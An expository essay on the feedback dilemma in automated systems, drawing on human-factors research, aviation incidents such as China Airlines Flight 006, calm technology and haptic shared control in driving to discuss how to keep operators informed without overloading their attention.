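# The feedback dilemma in automated systems: keeping operators informed without demanding attention they cannot sustain

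## What the feedback dilemma is

The feedback dilemma is a conflict in the design of automated systems between freeing people from watching the system and keeping them informed enough to correct it. To notice when the system does something unexpected, people need feedback, which is information from the system about its state, its actions and the effects of their own actions. Following that feedback takes attention, so a system that gives a great deal of it brings back the monitoring that automation was meant to remove. If the system gives very little, people miss errors they could have corrected.

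Engineers and psychologists have argued over this since at least the 1980s, mostly about cockpits and industrial plants. Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) introduced the name in *Intervention User Interfaces*, while examining how well computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's "golden rules" of interface design apply when machines do most of the work. One rule is to offer informative feedback. It suits software that people operate step by step, with a response to every major action. When a house or a car largely runs itself, its user takes few actions and so gets few responses. Schmidt and Herrmann's aims make this partly a gain, since they want calm surroundings that demand little attention. But they also hold that "feedback directs attention to unexpected behavior", and a system that withholds feedback to preserve calm no longer does that.

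Schmidt and Herrmann reject constant monitoring as a remedy, partly because people find it hard to watch a machine for long stretches and then react in a crisis. They also see no sense in staying involved while the machine does what its user wants. This second objection would apply even to someone with perfect concentration.

### The automatic light

One of Schmidt and Herrmann's examples is a lamp with a motion sensor and a daylight sensor. It turns on when somebody moves in the dark and turns off after a set time. Its owner configures it beforehand by setting the timing and the sensors' thresholds. The owner can also intervene, which means making an exceptional, temporary change while the automation is running, such as keeping the light on longer or turning it off early. They call even this simple automation conceptually complex.

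On an ordinary evening, the light comes on when the owner walks in and goes off when she leaves. Seeing the light change is all the feedback she needs, and a phone message announcing it would be a nuisance.

When an automatic hallway light fails to come on at night, the bulb may have died, or a coat may be hanging over the motion sensor. A new street lamp may be keeping the daylight sensor's reading above the threshold for darkness. Somebody may also have switched the light off last week and forgotten about it. These faults all look the same from the hallway, but each needs a different remedy. The fault may also be days old, because a working lamp is also off when the hallway is empty.

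In a harder case, she sits down on the stairs to read a letter, keeps still, and the light goes out even though both sensors and the timer have worked correctly. The system cannot warn her, because its sensor readings do not distinguish a motionless reader from an empty hallway. Schmidt and Herrmann note that people typically intervene because of needs that the automated system could not foresee. This limits the usefulness of keeping a system silent until something unexpected happens, since whether an event is unexpected depends on what the person was expecting, which the lamp cannot detect.

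She waves an arm, then presses the switch to keep the light on. Now she needs to find out whether the lamp is lit because of her press or her wave, and whether it will stay lit for ten minutes, until morning, or until somebody presses again. If she had instead pressed the switch to keep the hallway dark while a child slept nearby, the next person through would find that the lamp doesn't respond and could reasonably conclude that it was broken.

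Forgetting to undo an override on a hallway lamp may lead to a stubbed toe, but forgetting to turn a safety system back on can lead to serious injury. *Intervention and EUD* (Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling, 2019) gives the example of a fall detector under an elderly person's carpet, which the household turns off while the grandchildren are jumping around. If nobody turns it back on, it won't raise an alarm when the person falls. According to Schmidt and Herrmann, truck drivers regularly cause highway accidents because they switch off automatic distance braking and forget to restore it. The "party button" on many central heating systems prevents this kind of problem by keeping the heating on for one night and then automatically returning to the usual schedule the next day.

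### Four things feedback can tell a person

The single word "feedback" covers several kinds of information, and the hallway lamp shows how far apart they are:

1. What the automation is doing. The lamp is waiting for movement, or it is lit and will go off in two minutes.
2. That something is unusual. The bulb has failed, or the daylight sensor has been registering daylight for thirty hours.
3. Whether an intervention is in force. Somebody has overridden the lamp, and automatic operation returns at seven.
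4. What the intervention has changed. This lamp will stay dark, but the burglar alarm that uses the same motion sensor is still working.

Designers were asking for reports of activity and trouble long before 2017. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, calls for automated systems to keep users informed of their operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation. The same list of minimum requirements includes a manual override. "Operating mode" could be read broadly to include whether an override is in force, but the list doesn't require systems to show what the override has changed.

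Schmidt and Herrmann explicitly added demands for feedback on whether an intervention is occurring and on its impact. Someone who does a whole job by hand needs neither, because she knows that she is in charge and sees what she is doing. Once control passes back and forth between a person and a machine, the person can be wrong about both, and so can everyone else who depends on the machine. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates this with an office coffee machine. If one person asks for extra water in a single cup, the next person must be able to count on the usual amount.

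These kinds of information place different demands on attention. A lamp is waiting for movement nearly all the time, so constantly reporting this is accurate but almost never useful. A correct warning of trouble is useful, but the system must first detect the trouble. Confirming an override is easy when somebody presses the switch, because that person is already paying attention. It is harder to tell them later that the override has expired or failed to expire, because by then they are thinking about something else.

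Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, propose varying feedback as people's needs change. People get feedback when they start using an automated process, less of it as their trust grows, and detailed feedback again shortly before they intervene. This requires someone or something to recognise that an intervention is coming, and the paper leaves open whether users will notice the need in time. The proposal therefore narrows the dilemma to the moment before an intervention, which is the moment that matters most.

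### From doing the work to supervising it

Researchers call the person responsible for a running automated system its operator, a term that fits the owner of the hallway lamp as well as a pilot. The operator's work is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report on a US National Research Council workshop, defines it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control. The machine makes the moment-to-moment corrections, while the person sets goals, watches and steps in.

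A supervisor who stops following what the system is doing is out of the loop, and may be unable to diagnose a problem or take over in time. The loop is the control loop, the cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) distinguish three positions for drivers in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. A driver who steers and monitors is in the loop, one who monitors while the car steers is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these positions as points on a continuum, which seems right because attention rarely switches off all at once.

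One thing the supervisor has to follow is the system's mode, the state that determines what the system will do and what its controls do. If movement has turned a lamp on, pressing the switch might keep it on. If an earlier press is already keeping it on, the same press might turn it off. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA on airline cockpits, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe the resulting mode errors, in which an operator does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes, so blaming either one alone doesn't explain the error. Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible automation makes new demands on its supervisor's attention, because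 somebody must follow which mode it is in and what it is doing there.

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Pilots describing such incidents to researchers asked questions like "What is it doing now?" Woods and Sarter found that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions are present together: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The lamp that turns off while a reader sits still can meet all three conditions.

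Woods and Sarter's cockpit evidence gives reason to doubt that more feedback alone would keep crews informed. Crews generally discovered that they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. The displays had carried data about the automation, but the crews had not taken it in. Woods and Sarter described the dilemma in substance nineteen years before it was named, when they warned designers against feedback that comes too often and too soon, and equally against feedback that comes too weakly and too late.

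### Why better automation sharpens the conflict

The problem gets worse for operators as machines improve. If a machine errs once in 100 runs, an operator who checks every run finds one error per 100 checks. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, the operator finds one error per 1,000 checks. Each check takes as much effort as before but is a tenth as likely to find an error, so people check less. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial process control, that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period.

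An operator's skill at running a chemical process by hand fades along with attention. Bainbridge explained that an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time monitoring may be a novice again when the automation fails. Such an operator has to make a correction and wait for feedback to see what it did. If the reading then looks wrong, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is at fault or the correction was clumsy, so even accurate feedback is difficult to use.

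The operator also may not know what the process has been doing recently. People who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone called in by an alarm hasn't had that time. Automatic control can even hide a growing fault by counteracting it, which keeps the readings steady until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

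Mica Endsley, who studies how people stay aware of a situation, calls the general pattern the automation conundrum. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2016) quotes her as saying that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

Better automation can still improve the overall result when operators become less attentive. In an invented example, a machine errs in 10 out of 1,000 runs and its operator, who is used to trouble, catches nine of the errors, so one gets through. Engineers then cut the errors to one in 1,000 runs, but the operator, who has stopped looking closely, catches only half of them, so one gets through in every 2,000 runs. The machine errs a tenth as often, but half as many errors still get through. If the operator stopped catching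 errors altogether, one error would get through in every 1,000 runs, the same as at the start.

The strain grows with the number of automated processes. If thirty devices in a house each send two notices a day, they produce sixty interruptions a day, even if each notice is sensible on its own. Herrmann argues that people in such a house have neither the time nor the capacity to oversee every process in detail. He applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, arguing that users should not have to monitor an AI system closely or correct it repeatedly, and that a system that requires this should be replaced or reconfigured.

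### Five answers and two questions of fact

Designers and researchers have offered five main answers to the dilemma. The first is for automation to report continually on what it is doing and will do next, so that its operator can follow along. The second is to keep the information at the edge of attention, where people can sense it without concentrating and turn to it when they need to. The third is for the system to stay silent unless something matters, which requires it to identify what matters. The fourth, Schmidt and Herrmann's own, is to design around intervention, so that people who have not been watching can still step in quickly, for a limited time and with visible effect. The fifth is for software to do the routine checking and leave people the cases it picks out.

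How well any of these works depends partly on whether people can keep watching a system that rarely fails, and on whether they know, when they step in, who is in control and what their override did.

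## The case for automation that reports continually

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman made the fullest argument for continual reporting in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published 1990). He blamed missing feedback for the harm commonly attributed to "overautomation", which was thought to cause accidents by pushing people out of the control loop. He accepted the problems that Bainbridge and other critics had described, including the irony that the equipment helps least when the work is hardest. Automation had become capable enough to take over routine work, but it could neither handle every abnormality nor pass on what a human colleague would mention in conversation. Norman thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more so, because the level in between caused the most trouble.

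### How an autopilot hides a growing fault

An autopilot compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. In a simplified version, a fault pushes the aircraft to the right with strength d, and the autopilot pushes back with strength c. The aircraft responds only to the net push, d − c, which stays at zero as long as the autopilot can match the fault. Once d exceeds the strongest correction available, the aircraft begins to turn. Instruments that display the aircraft's attitude therefore show almost no sign of the fault while it is growing, although the size of the correction reveals it from the start.

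Norman's main example is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that was cruising at 41,000 feet off California on February 19, 1985, when its outer right engine lost power. The thrust from the other three engines tended to swing the aircraft to the right. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. As it applied more correction, the pilots' control wheel turned further to the left. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorder, and the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) contains these readings:

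| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | centred | level |
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

For more than two and a half minutes, the wings stayed within a few degrees of level while the wheel turned to its limit. The autopilot could then correct no further, and the 747 rolled. The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50. The aircraft turned upside down and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control at about 9,500 feet. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

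Norman wrote that the crew was unaware of the developing problem and had too little time to respond once the autopilot reached its limit. The NTSB account gives his argument less support. The flight engineer had noticed the engine failure and told the captain, and the investigators thought the crew had more than enough time to prevent the upset. They gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

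The crew knew about the engine problem but not how much the autopilot was correcting for it. The investigators found that, apart from the falling airspeed, the turning wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that control was getting worse, and it was not part of the captain's regular scan. Boeing's training manual told pilots to use the wheel as a gauge after an engine failure, trimming the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disengaging the autopilot. A spoken remark about the wheel could have helped. It is less clear that more feedback would have helped in the last half minute, when the captain was staring at the airspeed indicator and did not see the bank plainly shown on the attitude indicator right beside it.

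The second case fits Norman's argument better. It comes from a captain's 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At 35,000 feet, the second officer of a three-engined airliner noticed that the level in fuel tank 3 was dropping, although all the engines were drawing from tank 2. He did not know why, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and while he was gone the captain saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. The first officer disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft started to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance. The second officer came back and reported fuel streaming from the wing. By then the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds, and the autopilot had been holding the wings level until it was disconnected.

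### The first officer who remarks on his corrections

Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain handing control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. If an engine weakens or a tank leaks, the autopilot compensates and the crew finds out by chance. The first officer would probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." Even if he doesn't understand the cause, just as the second officer in the fuel leak did not understand his gauges, saying that he is puzzled is enough to get other people looking.

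Norman argues that people can fall out of the loop without any automation, and cites a 1979 commuter crash on Cape Cod in which the captain was flying. The first officer made his callouts during the approach and got no reply. The captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead from a heart attack, but he was also the airline's president, had recently hired the first officer, and hardly ever answered callouts, so the first officer could infer nothing from his silence. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. These cases support Norman's claim, but they also suggest that the talkative first officer in his thought experiment is somewhat idealised, since human crews can be silent too.

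According to Norman, designers leave out reporting, despite its value, because the automation doesn't need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level has finished when the wings stay level, and telling the crew about it doesn't help the device do that. The crew needs the information only because equipment fails and unexpected events occur. Norman points out that a machine able to handle every possible situation would need no operator, and so no feedback.

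*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes how Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the nose down, so that the new model would handle like older ones. Boeing presumed that this function was fail-safe and would run in the background, and left it out of the flight crew manual and transition training. When faulty sensors triggered it on two flights, the pilots fought a system they did not understand, and both aircraft crashed. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), written by a NASA researcher for air traffic controllers, instead calls for designers to provide clear indications of the system's state, of coming changes of state, and of any situation in which an expected change cannot take place.

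Sometimes, though, it is better for automation not to report. Skraaning and colleagues point to electronic stability control, which compensates for a car's loss of traction without telling the driver and saves thousands of lives a year. They see little technical reason to make it report what it is doing, but leave open how to recognise such cases. One plausible test is whether the operator could act on a report. A driver in a skid has no time to do so, but the 737 pilots could have trimmed the aircraft by hand if they had known what was pushing the nose down.

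### Feedback that nobody noticed

Norman recognised that the autopilots in his own examples had in fact given continual feedback, because they physically moved the wheel in front of the pilots. While he was writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a full-motion 727 simulator at NASA. The second officer had read the accident report but still failed to notice the wheel. Norman concluded that the wheel's position was not very noticeable and that ordinary cockpit work had drawn attention elsewhere. One informal trial proves little, but the second officer had more reason to look at the wheel than an airline crew normally would.

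In the thought experiment, the wheel already supplied continual information, and the first officer adds judgment. He notices that the corrections have become unusual and decides that this is worth mentioning. An alarm uses a cruder test for what to report, and Norman criticized alarms that sound whenever one instrument crosses one threshold. Unlike an alarm, a colleague can raise a vague suspicion early, in a tone that does not demand that everyone stop work.

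Norman wanted systems that were "informative, yet nonintrusive" and said that nobody knew how to build them. One difficulty was detecting problems that designers had not anticipated. He thought any competent computer scientist could write a program to watch for excessive wheel deflection, but the next problem would involve another system and another anomaly. Recognising that tank 3 should not be emptying when the engines are drawing from tank 2 requires some understanding of how the aircraft's parts fit together. The other difficulty was giving enough feedback without intruding. Existing attempts either left too much out or were as intrusive as a nagging back-seat driver.

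Language models have removed much of the obstacle to conversation. They can put an observation into ordinary words, answer a follow-up question and shorten their remarks on request. They can also reason about a system from a description of it, which is closer to what Norman asked for than any autopilot of his day. They may still fall short of his first officer, because a model with no access to the autopilot's corrections cannot comment on them, and a model can easily produce too many remarks when each one takes little computation. Norman planned a formal experiment on his two scenarios, and the same design would suit a language model. Crews would face a slow leak with a silent autopilot, a human pilot or a commenting model, and the experimenters would measure how long it takes before somebody checks the wing. The experiment is needed because crews might stop listening even to fluent commentary.

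### What experiments on transparency found

Most of the experimental work concerns displays rather than conversation. Researchers call this subject automation transparency, meaning that people can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The most common framework is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which the US military research psychologist Jessie Chen and colleagues introduced. Its first level covers the system's current state and goals, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds projected outcomes. For example, a display for a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers might show the robot's remaining resources at the first level, add its priorities at the second, and add its projected future resources at the third.

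In a typical experiment, such as the one in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants choose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission. A decision aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A and offers another as Plan B. Participants accept or reject the recommendation, and the experimenters vary how much of the aid's reasoning appears on the screen.

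*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that more transparency in automated advice helped people distinguish good advice from bad and make correct decisions faster. They also reported lower workload. Information about the system's confidence in its advice did not improve accuracy.

The broader evidence is favourable but patchier. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, about half of them military, selected from 1,575 screened papers. Overall, transparency appeared to improve performance and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, without adding mental workload. Van de Merwe then ran an experiment on 34 ship navigators supervising automated collision avoidance. His dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human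 Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but none on mental workload.

However, van de Merwe and colleagues limited their favourable conclusion to people who respond to a system's proposals or actively supervise it. They did not extend it to people who only monitor the system, the role closest to that of the 747's captain. A participant who must accept or reject each recommendation is already looking at the display and has a reason to read it. The experiment tests whether an explanation improves a judgment, and provides little evidence about whether somebody who has watched an autopilot work properly for ten hours would notice the same explanation.

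Skraaning and colleagues were more sceptical of the experiments built on the SAT model. Performance sometimes improved as the model predicted and sometimes did not. Effects on workload were mostly weak or confined to some of its dimensions. One study found small effects on situation awareness and another found none. Skraaning and colleagues also noted that a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues found effects on trust only in particular blocks of the data and reported no results on situation awareness. Different research teams had put different information at the same nominal level of transparency, so even the positive results are hard to combine. Skraaning and colleagues warned that a display that discloses everything would almost certainly overload operators, and cited a 2009 experiment in which transparency may have distracted operators from their main tasks.

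The value of a display also seems to depend on what it explains. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency may be a powerful way to offset the harm done by hidden automation in the individual components of a complex system. They urged caution in extending this to automation that acts more like an independent agent. The first finding supports Norman's argument, because his autopilots were hidden automation that each worked on a few controls.

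The timing of an explanation can matter as well. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect decision aid in a simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. Participants followed the aid's advice more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. Showing them confidence estimates alongside each recommendation brought no benefit. Some of what people need to know about a machine does not change from minute to minute, so they can learn it once instead of following a running report.

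### Feedback through the hands

Fifteen years after publishing *Problem of Automation* (1990), Norman added a note to its abstract saying that it was still relevant, especially as automation moved into cars. Automation in a car can also report continually through touch, so the driver doesn't have to read or listen. The NTSB thought the 747's captain would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand, since he would have had to make the corrections himself. Haptic shared control, or shared control through touch, is meant to preserve the feel of making those corrections while the automation is on.

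The driver and the software both apply force to the steering wheel, which remains mechanically connected to the front wheels. When the software steers left, the driver feels the wheel pull left. She can follow the pull or resist it, and resisting does not switch the system off. Under traded control, by contrast, only one of them steers at a time, and the driver supervises while the software steers.

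De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, wrote up a debate they had staged for students for ten years. Abbink argues for shared control as long as the driver remains responsible for the car. Continuous forces let her feel what the automation is doing and where it is reaching its limits, and she is already holding the wheel if it fails. He cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers using shared control stayed in their lane, while every driver who had handed over the steering left the road. The study resembles Norman's comparison, but it changes two things at once, since the drivers who stayed on the road had more feedback and also had their hands in position to steer.

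De Winter argues for traded control and thinks the benefits of sharing are small. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers with shared steering averaged 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane, compared with 8.7 when steering alone. They also drove faster, at about 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which may offset some of the safety gained. The forces can be too faint to feel when the driver follows the software's path closely or holds the wheel loosely, so a driver who feels nothing can't be sure the system is off. If the software begins a lane change that the driver does not want, the two push against each other.

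De Winter's strongest numbers come from a simulator experiment in which drivers made emergency manoeuvres around a pedestrian. He uses the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. He estimates 10 collisions with full automation, 55 with shared control and strong guidance, and 228 with shared control and weak guidance. Drivers who kept some control often prevented the software from making the right manoeuvre. Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems from the comparison because they act only when a human would be too slow, and de Winter accuses him of using a definition to rule out the counterexamples. Abbink's distinction seems reasonable for the question of feedback, because a driver less than a second from a collision has no time to learn anything from the wheel, whereas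 the faults in Norman's cases developed over minutes.

Petermeijer, the moderator, proposes traded control in simple settings where the system can give plenty of warning before handing over control, and shared control where the system's limits are harder to predict. He also notes that there is little evidence for a central claim in Abbink's case, that physical contact keeps drivers mentally engaged. After enough uneventful hours, a driver's attention may drift even if her hands are on the wheel.

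Even if touch works as Abbink hopes, the driver must keep hold of the wheel, a requirement Abbink readily accepts. She no longer has to read a display, but she still cannot turn to something else. Shared control also requires a control that the operator is already holding, which most automated systems, including the lamp in the hallway, do not have.

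## The case for staying at the edge of attention

A driver who shares the steering with software stays informed only while she holds the wheel. Information at the edge of attention would leave her hands and eyes free for something else. Weiser and Brown (1995), two researchers at Xerox PARC, called such designs calm technology. Their best-known example is the Dangling String, eight feet of plastic cord that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung from a small electric motor in a ceiling. She wired the motor to a nearby network cable, so that each bit of data made it twitch. The cord whirled madly with a characteristic noise when the network was busy, and twitched slightly every few seconds when it was quiet. It hung in an unused corner of a hallway, where people in many offices could see or hear it while they worked.

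### Moving between the edge and the centre

Weiser and Brown define the periphery as "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver usually ignores the engine's sound but notices an unusual noise at once, so she must have been sensing the engine all along. Calm technology lets information move easily between the periphery and the centre of attention. Weiser and Brown thought this would be calming partly because people can keep track of many more things at the periphery than at the centre. It also gives people some control, since they can turn to whatever seems wrong and act on it. A screen could display the same network traffic as the string, but people would have to stop and interpret its symbols.

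Weiser and Brown also compared an office that has a window onto the hallway with an open-plan office. Through the window, someone on the phone can notice a colleague looking in for the third time and decide whether to respond. In the open-plan office, they feel obliged to respond to a colleague hovering beside the desk, out of politeness. Weiser and Brown concluded that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of moving things between the periphery and the centre of attention.

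That rule fits the office window better than the engine. An unusual engine noise gets the driver's attention whether or not she chose to listen, and she would be worse off if it didn't. An operator needs to be free to leave information at the edge of her attention, but she also needs some signals strong enough to bring her back. *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (Long and Chilton, 2023) illustrates calm design with the designer Amber Case's example of a kettle. Its owner pays attention while setting it up, then walks away and comes back when it whistles. Even this example of calm design depends on an interruption, since the loud whistle makes it safe for her to forget the kettle.

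The need for calm grows with the number of machines. Weiser and Brown, in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, published the following year, expected each person to have many computers, in walls, clothing, light switches and cars. They wanted people to remain "serene and in control" among them. Serenity is easier to provide, since a designer could achieve it by removing every display, but control depends on what people notice when something goes wrong.

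### What a dark panel means

Airliners use a stricter version of the idea, known as the dark cockpit. On an Airbus overhead panel, the system buttons generally stay unlit when the systems are in their normal state for flight. An amber light marks a fault, and a white one marks a system that somebody has switched off. A pilot can check dozens of systems at a glance because anything lit deserves a look. Unlike the hallway lamp, the white light also shows that an override is in force, including to people who were not there when somebody pressed the button.

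The weakness of a dark panel is that it can hide a fault. A fault light stays dark when all is well, but also when its bulb has burned out, its wire has broken or its sensor has failed. Pilots can check the bulbs by pressing a test switch that lights every indicator, but this does not test the sensors. Engineers can add a circuit that turns on an amber light when a sensor stops sending plausible readings. This catches many of the silent failures, although the circuit can fail silently too.

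The Dangling String twitches every few seconds even when the network is quiet, so a cord that hangs completely still indicates a fault somewhere between the network and the motor. Engineers call a regular signal of this kind a heartbeat. It lets people tell a quiet network from a fault without a separate test. However, thirty devices with heartbeats would fill a room with small movements. Somebody also has to notice when a movement stops, which is harder than noticing when one starts.

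A heartbeat also shows only that the parts producing it are working. If a smoke alarm's light blinks whenever the battery has power, the blinking is no evidence that the sensor would respond to smoke. A designer who wants silence to be trustworthy has to run the heartbeat through the same sensor and wiring that would carry the warning, and preferably have a second device raise an alert when the heartbeat stops. This would be excessive for a hallway lamp but reasonable for the fall detector under an elderly person's carpet, because the household hopes for weeks of silence and a dead detector would produce the same silence.

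### Why people miss a faint signal of a rare event

Even a working signal is useless if nobody notices it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA simulation of human operators. Their formula for the chance that someone attends to an area of interest (AOI), meaning one of the places she could look, is:

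P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters describe the display or surroundings, and the lower-case letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the person.

- **Salience (S)** is how much an event stands out. Gore and colleagues rate it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. A display with no such event has no salience.
- **Effort (EF)** is the work of moving the eyes and head. It equals the angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1.
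- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often the person expects something to change there, from 0 to 1.
- **Value (V)** is how much the information matters. For each task, the modeller multiplies the importance of the task by the relevance of the place to it, then adds the results.

Gore and colleagues give an example in which avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is irrelevant to avoiding a collision and has a relevance of 0.4 to holding speed and heading, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

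An invented case shows what the formula implies for calm displays. An operator is writing a report, with a status lamp 45 degrees to one side. A fault matters more than the report, so the lamp has a value of 0.7 and the report 0.3. All the weights are 1. The results can be below 0 or above 1, so they are better read as scores for comparing places than as probabilities.

| Where she could look | S | EF | EX | V | Score |
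|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| The lamp, with no fault | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The lamp changes colour for a rare fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| The lamp changes colour for a common fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| The lamp flashes for a rare fault | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The same change of colour scores higher than the report when faults are common but lower when they are rare, even though the lamp is more than twice as valuable. A designer can compensate for the low expectancy by making the lamp flash, but then it is no longer a peripheral signal. Moving the lamp right beside the report would also work, because removing the effort of looking over to it raises its score to 1.7, but there is only room there for one such lamp, not thirty.

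Flight simulations confirm that pilots often miss events they do not expect. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies of events such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. On average, pilots missed 32% of them. Outside the window, they missed 50% of events that came as a complete surprise and 23% of those that followed an earlier failure in the same experiment. A compelling display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit may explain part of this gap, because more of the surprise events came from studies that used one. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of events whether or not there had been an earlier failure.

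Wickens and colleagues then simulated the same situations with an extended version of SEEV. The simulated eye moved twice a second, and an event counted as missed if the eye did not reach it within 7.5 seconds. The model's predictions for six situations were all within 14 percentage points of the pooled results.

SEEV is much worse at predicting attention to small objects in a crowded scene. Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, recorded the eye movements of eight experienced drivers in a simulator. The model accounted for 75% of the variation in where people looked when the view was divided into the road ahead, the dashboard and everything else. For individual vehicles, signs and traffic lights at intersections, it accounted for about 3%, no better than randomly chosen values. The researchers had left out effort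 and treated every object as equally salient, so they tested only half the formula. Even so, SEEV has better support for predicting how people divide their attention among a few displays than for predicting whether someone will glance at a particular lamp.

The model also predicts where people look, whereas Weiser and Brown were interested in what people pick up without looking. Testing that requires signals people can sense while looking elsewhere.

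### Signals through the skin and the corner of the eye

Such signals have some theoretical support. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* distinguishes focal vision, which people use to read text and recognise symbols, from ambient vision, which senses movement and orientation across the whole visual field. If the two draw on separate capacities, a pilot could notice movement at the edge of her view while reading an instrument. A signal felt through touch should interfere with reading even less.

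Nadine Sarter and her students tested both channels in experiments on mode changes that the automation makes without a command from the pilot. Cockpits announce these changes mainly in small text, which pilots have to look at directly to read.

Aaron Sklar and Sarter published the experiment on touch in 1999. They recruited 21 flight instructors who averaged over 600 flight hours. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), a third received only the usual visual cues, a third only a vibration from a small device on the wrist, and a third both. The pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the mode changes, while both groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. The pilots with vibration also responded to one kind of event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second sooner.

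Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* adds that the pilots also flew the simulator and looked out for other events, such as nearby traffic, while watching for mode changes. The vibrations did not make them worse at following the flight path or spotting traffic, and the advantage over visual cues was greatest when the workload was heavy. A vibration on the inner wrist signaled one kind of mode change and a vibration on the outer wrist signaled another, and pilots confused the two in only seven of 168 cases. But they sometimes missed a vibration when the arm receiving it was busy, for example with the aircraft's controls.

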